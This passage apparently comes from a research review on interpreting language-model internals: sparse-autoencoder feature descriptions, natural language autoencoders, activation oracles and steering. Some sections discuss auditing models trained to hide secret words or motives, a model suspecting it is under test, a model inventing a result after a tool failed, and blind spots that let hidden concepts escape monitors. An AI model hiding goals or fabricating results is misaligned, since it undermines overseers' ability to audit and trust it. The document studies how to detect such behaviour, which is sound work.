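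Features that behave differently can also have the same description. Three features in layers 6, 19 and 29 were all described as "references to coffee", but they were active on different parts of the same text. A feature described as mentions of climate change was active on 96.67 percent of tokens. Its strongest examples may well have been about the climate, but they could account for only a tiny part of its activity.

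Ronge and colleagues looked for problem cases and don't claim that their selection is representative, so the study shows that these errors occur in widely used descriptions but not how common they are. Their context tests added only a few words around the term of interest.

### Features that miss similar text

The drinks feature's failure to activate on "coffee" could mean that its description is too broad, or that the feature misses a case it should cover. Tian and colleagues separated these possibilities by measuring sensitivity without using a description. Sensitivity is the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to its activating examples.

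One study measured each feature's sensitivity using 15 short passages that activated it, taken from 2 million tokens of text. Ten had the strongest activations, and five were sampled from the rest with more weight on stronger ones. Each passage consisted of the active token and the ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini read the passages and wrote ten new ones with the traits they had in common. The sensitivity score is the share of these new passages that activate the feature.

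In early trials, adding an automatically generated description to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. The researchers attribute this to the descriptions being too general.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Most features scored well, but a high interpretability score did not guarantee high sensitivity. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6 percent) were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 (2 percent) on at most a fifth. Across all features tested, the correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24.

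Poor imitation is an unlikely explanation for most of the new passages' failures to activate their features, although the sample is small. Annotators compared 102 texts with real activating examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 percent of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their feature "indistinguishable" from the real examples. They gave the same rating to 83 percent of the 24 texts that did activate the feature. They rated all 16 texts written for other features as weakly related or unrelated.

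Missing context may still explain some of the failures. In about 30 percent of the generated passages, five or fewer tokens came before the word that should have activated the feature, and these passages failed more often than the others. Eight highly interpretable features were active on none of their ten passages, and three of them may have failed because the passages began with the key word. These three might work normally in running text.

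Average sensitivity was lower for larger dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Sensitivity also fell with dictionary size among smaller SAEs of seven designs. Absorption is a known cause of low sensitivity, and it also becomes more frequent in larger dictionaries. Among SAEs of the same size, those that used more features per token had higher sensitivity.

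The results cover only part of each dictionary. Tian and colleagues excluded features that had fewer than 15 examples in the 2 million tokens or were inactive on more than a tenth of their own examples after the examples were shortened. In the main test, these rules left 2,061 of 10,000 features. In the comparison of SAE sizes, the researchers excluded 51 percent of features from the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79 percent from those with a million.

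The rule about shortened examples makes the test fairer, but it removes the features that depend on longer context. The 6 percent figure therefore applies to common features that usually need no more than ten preceding tokens to activate. The decline with dictionary size persisted when the researchers changed the cut-off or adjusted for how often features were active. The rule may even hide part of this decline, because it removed more features from the larger dictionaries.

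The interpretability score is also somewhat uncertain. It comes from SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) advises against using two of SAEBench's measures and finds more random variation in the others than researchers had assumed. Some of the 1,347 features may have passed 0.9 by chance.

### One description for each meaning

If a feature has several meanings, a single description has to omit some of them or become vague enough to cover them all. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that writes several descriptions instead. PRISM works in three steps:

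1. Percentile sampling: rank web passages of 512 tokens by the feature's average activation and take 1,000 passages spread evenly over the top 1 percent.
2. Clustering: convert each passage to a vector that represents its meaning, then sort the vectors into five clusters.
3. Labelling: show Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 strongest passages in each cluster and have it describe what they share.

Sampling from the whole top 1 percent captures meanings that don't appear in the top 20. For example, researchers had earlier labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM gave it separate descriptions for quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

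The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between vectors for a feature's five descriptions, so a low value indicates several meanings. The method always produces five clusters, but a feature with one meaning should receive five similar descriptions. One of the researchers labelled the clusters for six features without seeing the model's descriptions and gave similar ratings of how varied they were. Six features and one annotator are too few to show that the score is reliable.

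The description score tests each description separately. A language model writes passages that fit the description, and the AUROC measures how well the feature's activations distinguish those passages from ordinary text. A second version of the score takes the difference between the feature's average activations on the passages and on ordinary text, then divides it by the spread of activations on ordinary text. The table gives the AUROCs, and its last column shows the AUROC for the single description from a competing method.

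| Units and descriptions | Best of five | Average of five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 XL neurons, descriptions of other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 | |
| GPT-2 XL neurons, descriptions of random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 | |

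The last two rows are randomisation checks. In one, the researchers replaced each neuron's descriptions with those of other neurons. In the other, they had the language model describe clusters of unrelated sentences. The average scores fell almost to 0.5, as expected, but the best of five random descriptions still scored 0.65 or 0.68. Picking the highest of five noisy scores makes a description look successful even when none of the five is about the neuron.

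The 0.85 should therefore be compared with a baseline of about 0.65 rather than 0.5. The difference of 0.20 suggests that PRISM found real information about these neurons. But the study's main comparison favours PRISM, because it compares the best of PRISM's five descriptions with another method's only description. On average, PRISM's descriptions were about as good as the single ones for GPT-2 XL and slightly worse in the other three cases.

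The low values for SAE features may partly come from the formula. As printed, it gives no credit for ties, and an SAE feature is often 0 both on text that fits a description and on text that doesn't. The study's conclusion that neurons yield more reliable interpretations than SAE features is therefore uncertain.

Neither score measures how much of a feature's activity the five descriptions cover together, although greater coverage is the main reason for writing several. In the ferry example, the additional descriptions raise recall from 60 to 100 percent.

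### Explainers that use feedback

Newer explainers test their descriptions before finalizing them. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 to propose several explanations from the ten examples that activate a feature most strongly. GPT-5 then writes a test sentence for each explanation, and the system runs it through the network. Depending on the activations, GPT-5 accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or tries a different sentence. Finally, it combines the accepted explanations.

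Neuronpedia described one feature as "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The feature did not activate in tests with "won't" and "don't", and SAGE narrowed the description to "can't". SAGE also showed that a feature for locks in computer code did not activate on "He turned the lock on the door."

Han and colleagues scored the results in two ways. For generative accuracy, sentences were written from each description, and the score is the share of them that activated the feature to at least half of its highest activation in the original examples. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on new passages with high, medium and low activations. Averaged over three models and four layers, with ten features per layer, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 for Neuronpedia's descriptions to 0.59, and predictive accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.71.

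Revision improved generative accuracy much more than predictive accuracy. Generative accuracy is a form of precision, because it tests only text that fits the description. The revision process repeatedly runs nearly the same test, so a large gain is unsurprising. Predictive accuracy also penalises a description for activations it fails to predict.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses feature activations as feedback to train an explainer, which is a chat-tuned version of the model under study. The researchers add the feature's direction to the explainer's activations and first train it to reproduce Neuronpedia descriptions. The explainer then writes several candidate descriptions per feature, and another model writes texts for each candidate. A candidate's reward is the feature's highest activation on any of its texts. The researchers then train the explainer to prefer the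 candidate with the highest reward over a plausible one with a lower reward, and they repeat this once.

Generative accuracy averaged 49 percent over six combinations of model and layer, compared with 27 percent for Neuronpedia's default descriptions and 43 percent for those by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A stronger explainer without feedback therefore achieved most of the improvement. In a set of 2,000 features, He and colleagues also looked for pairs with dissimilar directions but very similar descriptions. Their measure of such pairs fell from 15.9 percent for the default descriptions to 3.7 percent, which addresses the confusion among coffee features.

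However, the reward counts only the highest activation. Suppose one description leads to five texts with activations of 60, 0, 0, 0 and 0, while another leads to five texts with activations of 50. The first description receives the higher reward, even though four of its five texts don't activate the feature. The reward also doesn't penalize a description for omitting one of the feature's meanings. For one feature, training changed "naval ships and their specifications" into a description of Royal Navy shipbuilding, commissioning and cancellations, and generative accuracy rose from 0 to 1. Even with that score, the feature could also respond to French ships.

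*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes features without example texts. It inserts a feature's decoder direction into a language model and trains the later layers to produce the feature's description. The training data are up to 48,000 Neuronpedia descriptions, which another model has filtered for quality. The trained model can describe features from other SAEs without a new corpus search, and a small adapter extends it to SAEs for other language models.

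The main score is the share of features whose new description agrees with Neuronpedia's, according to a judge. The largest model reached 52 percent in an early layer and 27 percent in a late one. A much smaller model reached only 5.5 percent in its last tested layer. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness, because Neuronpedia's descriptions are also inferred from activating examples. For example, if Neuronpedia describes a feature that detects "coff" as "references to coffee", a new description that repeats the mistake counts as a success.

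The encoder determines when a feature is active, so a description based only on the decoder direction can't show whether a word activates the feature by itself or only after "cup of". Researchers would still have to run texts through the network to find out.

### What a longer description buys

A few extra words can make a description more faithful. The description "ferries or chess" covers the 40 percent of a feature's activity that "ferries" misses, and a reader can still remember it. Adding that a feature for locks is inactive on door locks makes its description more precise and only slightly longer. In both cases, the added words let a reader correctly predict the feature's behaviour on many new texts.

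The benefit of adding explanations soon diminishes. When Han and colleagues increased the number of initial explanations from 5 to 10, average predictive accuracy rose from 0.648 to 0.664. With 15 it was 0.667, and many of the additional explanations were redundant. At the extreme, a description that listed every passage in which the feature was active would have perfect precision and recall on those passages but would not help predict the feature's activity in any other passage.

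Some of SAGE's descriptions come close to such a list. One names "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" as words that activate a feature, and "Amsterdam" and "hamster" as words that don't. This is probably more faithful than a short phrase about place names, and it correctly shows that the feature doesn't correspond to a familiar concept, but it hardly summarises anything. For such a feature, a different dictionary may be more useful than a longer description.

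A reasonable rule is to keep an additional clause in a description only if it improves predictions on text from a source the explainer hasn't seen. By that standard, several descriptions are worthwhile for a feature with a few distinct meanings, provided researchers score them as a set. PRISM's results don't yet show that the additional descriptions are worthwhile, because its best-of-five score counts only the best one.

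Even detailed descriptions leave out much of the information a network needs to perform well. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* describes an attempt to replace a running network's feature activations with predicted ones. Good predictions, whether from people or language models, would hardly reduce the network's performance, but the results were mostly negative.

The tests also favour descriptions of nearby words. SAGE's instructions for additional tests specify sentences of three to ten words, and the sensitivity study used passages of about 21 tokens. Texts this short can show an explainer that "can't" activates a feature and "won't" does not, but they cannot show that a feature is active only when a user mentioned coffee several turns earlier.

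## Describing single activations in words

A feature description has to cover every text in which the feature is active, so it can't record what the network represents at one point in one conversation. Instead, one can train a language model to describe what a single activation contains. Since an activation also depends on earlier text, the description can in principle reflect a remark made several turns before. The set S then contains only one input. However, faithfulness now also depends on the describing model, which was trained on a limited collection of activations.

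### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that tests a description by turning it back into an activation. It uses three copies of one language model:

1. The target model stays unchanged and supplies an activation h from a middle or late layer.
2. The verbaliser receives h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z, usually a few short paragraphs.
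3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to that depth, reads z and outputs an estimate ĥ of the activation.

The researchers scale every activation to length 1 and train the verbaliser and reconstructor to reduce the average squared error. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from the mean and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the mean would score 0.

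Claude Opus 4.5 first reads pieces of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking" about at the end of each. Training on these guesses gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The verbaliser and reconstructor are then trained together. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions with a low reconstruction error, while the reconstructor learns to map the current descriptions back to activations. A penalty limits how far the verbaliser drifts from its initial style. The final FVE is between 0.6 and 0.8.

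The descriptions have helped researchers find real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor had to discover a model's hidden motive without seeing its training data. The auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3 percent with other tools.

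By the same method, Claude appeared to suspect a test on 26 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. These percentages depend on the counting rule, which flags a conversation if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentions a test. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per description would be enough to flag about 5 percent of conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only for comparisons. As expected, it fell when they made test prompts more realistic and rose when they steered the model towards suspecting a test.

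### Invented details

Many statements in the descriptions are false. For a prompt containing one line of a poem about a carrot, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the prompt. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, a language-model judge found that the text supported 64 percent of claims about its theme, 28 percent of claims about named people or things, and 24 percent of claims about finer details. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, a description of a text on Korean history might name a king whom the text never mentions but who belongs to the right dynasty.

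Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens more often than false ones did, and that deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more. The difference in reconstruction error was too noisy to check single claims reliably. Both results concern claims about the input, which a reader can also check directly. A reader cannot directly check a claim that the model is planning to deceive someone, and the researchers look for other evidence before relying on such a claim.

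The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during joint training, even as reconstruction improved.

### Why good reconstruction allows false sentences

The reconstruction error is a single number for the whole description. For a given verbaliser, the best possible reconstructor returns the average of all the activations that lead to the description z, weighted by how likely each is to do so:

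ĥ(z) = E[h | z]

The lowest achievable error therefore depends on how the descriptions group activations, not on what the words mean. If the verbaliser wrote "chess" for every text about ferries and "ferry" for every text about chess, a reconstructor trained on these descriptions could do equally well. The initial examples, the style penalty and the models' existing knowledge of English make the usual meanings more likely, but low error is possible without them. A sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly, a distinction Šekrst and Geld (2026) also make in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

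Researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B by training one autoencoder on Claude's best initial guesses and another on guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. Another model then checked the claims in the resulting descriptions against the text.

| Initial guesses | Final FVE | True claims before joint training | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
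| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, although more than 99 percent of the second one's claims were false. A few correct words probably accounted for much of the reconstruction, because even the false guesses usually quoted the end of the text correctly. An autoencoder whose initial guesses covered only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the subject in a way the reconstructor could learn. These were small models with a reduced training set. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder is far more truthful, even though its FVE is only 0.61.

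Joint training did remove some irrelevant material. When the same sentence about destroying Carthage was added to every initial guess, it disappeared within 100 training steps. An unchanging sentence takes up space without helping to tell activations apart, whereas a false claim can be useful if it changes with the input.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a released reconstructor to judge competing descriptions of an activation. The description of the right activation beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions of itself with one claim made false only 60.2 percent of the time, which isn't clearly better than guessing, given a sample of 35 and a standard error of 6.7 points. The test treats the verbaliser's own description as true, so some of the edits may have replaced one false claim with another.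 That would make the result weaker evidence against the reconstructor, but it would also show how unreliable the original descriptions are.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor don't seem to rely on a private code. Denamganaï found that rewording a description hardly affected the reconstruction, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same after translating descriptions into French. But a paraphrase also preserves false claims, and these can still help the reconstructor. For example, a description that names the wrong king can still indicate the right dynasty after translation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness for each claim separately, as whether the claim is true of the activation and grounded in it.

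### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations instead of writing open-ended descriptions. An oracle's prompt gives the layer number, a placeholder token for each activation and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the target model's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

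h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 10), the method shortens v to (0, 5), the same length as h, and adds it to h to get (3, 9). This rescaling lets one oracle read activations from different layers, but it discards the original length of v.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about the target model's system prompt, such as what tone it prescribes.
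- Yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, including whether a statement is true.
- Predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, which requires no labels.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles only on activations from the original target model, then tested them on fine-tuned versions of it. In one test, each version had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. When the secret was an encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59 percent and the best earlier method 52 percent. The best oracles equalled or beat every other method on three of four auditing tasks. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often answer when they have little basis for an answer.

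### Whose knowledge the answer contains

An oracle can answer correctly without extracting anything specific to the target model. Suppose the target is given the input "United States" and a verbaliser correctly names the dollar as the country's currency. The verbaliser may have recovered only the country's name and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if it is available from a model's internal state but not from its inputs and outputs.

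They tested two earlier methods with models of about 8 billion parameters. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains a verbaliser to answer questions, as oracles do, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into an untrained model. On ordinary facts such as currencies, Llama 3.1 8B with LIT was 64 percent accurate on average. The same model also scored 64 percent when given the text and the question but no activations.

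Li and colleagues next trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. When an ordinary language model answered the questions from this reconstructed text, it again averaged 64 percent. LIT could therefore have achieved its results on these questions by recovering the text and then answering from general knowledge.

For a harder test, the researchers invented people and fine-tuned a target model on their biographies. The verbaliser had not seen the biographies, and the input did not include the attributes. In the first version, attributes such as country and favourite food fitted the person's name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third they made up both the names and the attributes. The table gives averages over six attributes.

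| Facts the target model had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled attributes | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT did best when the name offered a clue and almost completely failed when it didn't. Patchscopes scored higher on shuffled attributes, but it produced one output per layer and was marked correct if any of them contained the answer, so lucky guesses counted as successes. With activations from the shuffled model, the answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the shuffled ones that model had learned.

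The researchers also ran the reverse test, giving the made-up facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. A faithful verbaliser should have scored 0, but LIT averaged 27 percent. It did no better when both models had learned the facts, averaging 24 percent. Guessing explains part of both scores, because each attribute had at most ten possible values in these two tests.

### Evidence of information beyond the text

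Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled attributes on their own version of the dataset. The open models' oracles named about 14 percent of attributes correctly, compared with 5 percent for untrained models, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. Most answers were wrong, but the input contained only the person's name, so these oracles seem to have read some knowledge stored in the target's weights.

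The secret-word test is stronger evidence because the prompts are the same for every word. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, point out that no method without the activations could identify more than one of their 20 words in 20 attempts. All four oracles they tested did much better, which neither general knowledge nor a perfect copy of the prompt would explain.

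In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen3-8B read either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations, and it was more accurate with the descriptions for nearly all of 32 wordings of the question. If the descriptions had merely repeated parts of the text, they should have been no more useful than the text itself.

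This shows that the descriptions can reveal information that Qwen doesn't state when asked. It doesn't completely rule out a contribution from the verbaliser, which may have learned during training to draw better inferences from the same clues. A more capable reader could also get the information from the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

Descriptions were less helpful for explaining behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. If Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge used the description to decide whether the mark had caused the error. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the researchers' changes to the method raised it much. They cite another study in which predictions about the effects of changing a prompt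 were no better when made with activation-based tools, including natural language autoencoders, than when made from the conversation alone. A single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in a different context.

### Confidence in an oracle's answers

An auditor needs a way to tell an oracle's good answers from its guesses. Torrielli and colleagues compared several measures of confidence on 6,000 secret-word trials per oracle. The AUROCs in the table show how well each measure separates correct answers from incorrect ones. "Agreement" is the share of 20 sampled answers that name the most common word, and "forced choice" scores each of the 20 possible words directly.

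| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, forced choice | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Asking an oracle for a numerical confidence score was useless because Gemma-2-9B answered "100" almost every time and Qwen3.6-27B was more confident on average when it was wrong. Forced choice worked best, partly because it excludes generic words such as "secret" or "password", which made up most of the wrong free answers. The oracles had therefore extracted more information than their written answers showed.

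Forced choice requires a list of possible answers, which someone looking for an unknown motive doesn't have, so agreement is the more practical measure in that case. With agreement at its default setting, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 to 18 percentage points, and five labelled secret words were enough to tune it further. But agreement measures only an oracle's consistency. An oracle that fills gaps from its own knowledge, as the verbalisers did with the stereotyped attributes, could give the same false answer 20 times. The secret-word task can't reveal this problem because general knowledge doesn't favour any of the words.

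### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that oracles read a model less well when trained on that model's own activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, then trained an oracle on each copy's activations. The results below are for copies trained only on the word game, in which the model gives hints without saying the word.

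| Oracle's training activations | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| From the original model | 94% | 99% |
| From a copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| From a copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

A linear probe could identify the hidden word from the third kind of oracle's own activations, so the information still reached the oracle. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 made the correct answer more likely, so the failure arose on the way to the output. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but find "moon", and the oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

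The hidden word probably left a trace in every training activation without helping to answer the training questions, so the oracle could learn to ignore it. The differences were smaller for copies that had also learned to refuse direct requests for the word, and the study covers only one base model. Natural language autoencoders could have a similar weakness. Anything that is the same in every activation is part of the mean, which the reconstructor can supply without a description. The descriptions may therefore omit a concept present throughout the training contexts, so an auditor can't treat its absence as evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

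### Training for accuracy

One response is to reward true statements directly. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, using a language model to check each description against the text. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss on most other tests. But when they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward covers only claims that the text can confirm or refute, so it may not make statements about the interpreted model's reasoning more accurate.

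Training longer on reconstruction alone can make descriptions less useful. At first, the descriptions became better for identifying the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer, but they later became worse for this while reconstruction kept improving.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) describe a method called AVPO. An inverter first reconstructs the source text from the activation of the text's last token, without seeing a question. A separate language model then answers questions using only the reconstruction, so a user can inspect what the answer is based on.

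To improve the inverter, the researchers sample eight reconstructions of each text and score them with

R = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.30A

where G measures whether the reconstruction supports a correct answer about the main idea and D does the same for a detail. A measures the overlap in names and numbers between the reconstruction and the source. Training then makes high-scoring reconstructions more likely than low-scoring ones.

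On short texts processed by Llama 3.1 8B, the average score for main ideas and details was 0.61, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle and 0.49 for the best earlier method. A smaller inverter from another model family scored 0.62. The same language model supplied the training rewards and graded this test, so part of the gain may reflect that model's grading biases.

One test used 250 one-sentence patient summaries, which were unlike the training texts. A different model graded the test, and a rule-based check compared names, ages and sexes.

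| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% |
| AVPO before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% |
| AVPO after preference training | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% |
| No information about the patient | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

AVPO produced far fewer invented names, but this improvement was already present before preference training, which slightly increased their number. The improvement therefore came from the inverter's other design choices, such as reconstructing text without a question that calls for a name. Preference training also reduced accuracy on the patient's sex to the level of an answer given without any information, and it raised the share of heavily repetitive reconstructions in the main test from 0.6 to 28 percent.

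AVPO's stated aim is to recover the input, so it doesn't overcome Li and colleagues' objection. It makes invented details easier to notice, but it isn't designed to report a secret or belief that the input text doesn't contain.

### Longer passages

A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so Fraser-Taliante and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every activation in texts of more than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors of longer texts therefore have to choose which positions to read, and they can miss information that appears only briefly.

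Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a window and described the average. Wider windows made it harder to recover a secret word, which was most visible at the start of the model's reply. In another test, Qwen invented a result because one of its tools was broken. Signs of the invention were present throughout the false passage, so descriptions revealed it more often as the window widened, until the window extended beyond that passage. Results in this test varied widely between training runs. A suitable window width therefore depends on how long the relevant information persists, which an auditor may not know in advance.

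## What directions and features cause in different contexts

Descriptions such as "mentions of coffee" are normally based on texts in which a feature is active, so they don't cover the feature's effects. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) therefore treats a feature as a pair of vectors. The encoder vector determines when the feature is active, and the feature then adds the decoder vector to the residual stream, where later layers process it together with the rest of the context. A feature that is active exactly when a text mentions a ferry could make the word "ferry" more likely to come next, or less likely, to avoid repetition. The description "ferries" would be right in both cases, so a reader couldn't reliably predict the feature's effect from it.

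### Ablation, steering and patching

Researchers test what a feature or direction causes by changing an activation and running the rest of the network. They often measure the result in logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities for each possible next token.

Ablation removes a feature:

1. Run a text up to the SAE's layer and encode the activation.
2. Set the strength z of the chosen feature to 0.
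3. Decode the altered code and put the result in place of the activation.
4. Run the remaining layers and compare the logits with those from the unaltered code.

Steps 2 and 3 subtract z·d from the reconstruction, where d is the feature's decoder direction. If step 4 compared against the original activation, the difference would also include the SAE's reconstruction error.

Steering adds a direction v, scaled by a chosen coefficient α, to an activation h. The model then continues its computation from h′ = h + αv. A negative α shifts the activation in the opposite direction.

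Activation patching copies part of the network's state from one input to another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" (A) and "The Colosseum is in" (B). Researchers run A and store the activation of one component, then run B with the stored activation in that component's place. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. To patch only along a direction v of length 1, they use

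h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

If h_A is (5, 2), h_B is (1, 7) and v is (1, 0), the patched activation is (5, 7).

### The same intervention in different contexts

Lampinen and colleagues took their truth readings at the answer token, too late to influence the answer. To test steering, they fitted a new direction at the token before the answer, using general factual questions with and without the opposite-day prompt. Steering along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer yes to questions about chakras in an empty context, but more likely to answer no after the chakra conversation. For questions about consciousness, the effect was similar with and without the preceding conversation, so a test that succeeds in one long conversation may not give the same result in another.

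The direction may have kept its meaning despite the reversal, with only its use changing. After the chakra conversation, Gemma gave the non-factual answer to every chakra question. If the direction encodes "the true answer is yes" and the role requires the opposite of the truth, a push towards yes should produce more noes. The experiment can't distinguish this from a reversal in the direction's meaning. It also doesn't show whether the directions from the answer token cause anything.

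Schouten and colleagues, whose error scores measured how premises affect truth probes, also shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama2-13b. They shifted them by the average distance between true and false statements. The probe's probability then fell for hypotheses that followed from the premise and rose for those that contradicted it, as expected if the model uses the direction for inference. The largest change was about ten percentage points. They measured this change with the same direction they had used to shift the premise, so the test doesn't show what the model would have answered.

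Logistic regression had the smallest effect of the three methods compared, although it gave the most accurate probes in the smaller Llama2-7b. The direction that best detects a concept may therefore not be the best one for changing it, for instance if later layers make little use of that direction.

The coffee study by Ronge and colleagues shows how steering depends on the prompt and the coefficient:

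| Feature description (shortened) | Prompt | Coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of coffee | "My favorite drink is" | 2 | Coffee instead of a margarita |
| References to coffee | People lower something at a funeral | −20 | "Casket" and similar words instead of "coffin" |
| Exposure to hazards | Camera settings | −10 | Avoids the word "exposure" |
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | 1 | Soccer instead of baseball |
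| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | 2 | Tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | 5 | Coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | 6 and 8 | Tea, and coffee only afterwards |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | 2, 5 and 10 | American robin instead of hummingbird |

The effects of the "coffin" and "exposure" features match the texts in which the features are active. Their descriptions are wrong, but a corrected one, such as "words that begin with coff", would cover both activity and effect. The tennis and pigeon features are more troubling because their effects don't follow from their activity.

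The researchers generated 70 tokens per setting with one fixed random seed. Because the model chose its words partly at random, a slight disturbance might be enough to turn baseball into soccer. Many samples per coefficient would show whether the tennis feature makes soccer more likely. They also found that steering worked best in the middle layers, but tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and had little influence in late ones.

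### Removing one feature in many contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how consistent such effects are. They studied three kinds of SAE at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. For up to 64 contexts in which a feature is active, they removed it and recorded

Δ = (logits without the feature) − (logits with the feature)

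At the SAE's own layer, removing the feature always changes the activation along the same line. Later layers combine this change with the rest of the context, so Δ can point in different directions across contexts.

The researchers scaled every Δ to length 1 and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts. Suppose removing a feature lowers the logit for "Paris" in two contexts and the logit for "Rome" in a third. Written as (Paris, Rome), the scaled effects are (−1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so the three cosines are 1, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.33. The feature has no single effect, but all its effects lie in a plane. The researchers also tested for weaker patterns like this, including effects that stay within a few dimensions, form clusters, or lie along one line but point in both directions. They called the remaining effects diffuse, or left them unclassified if no test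 fit.

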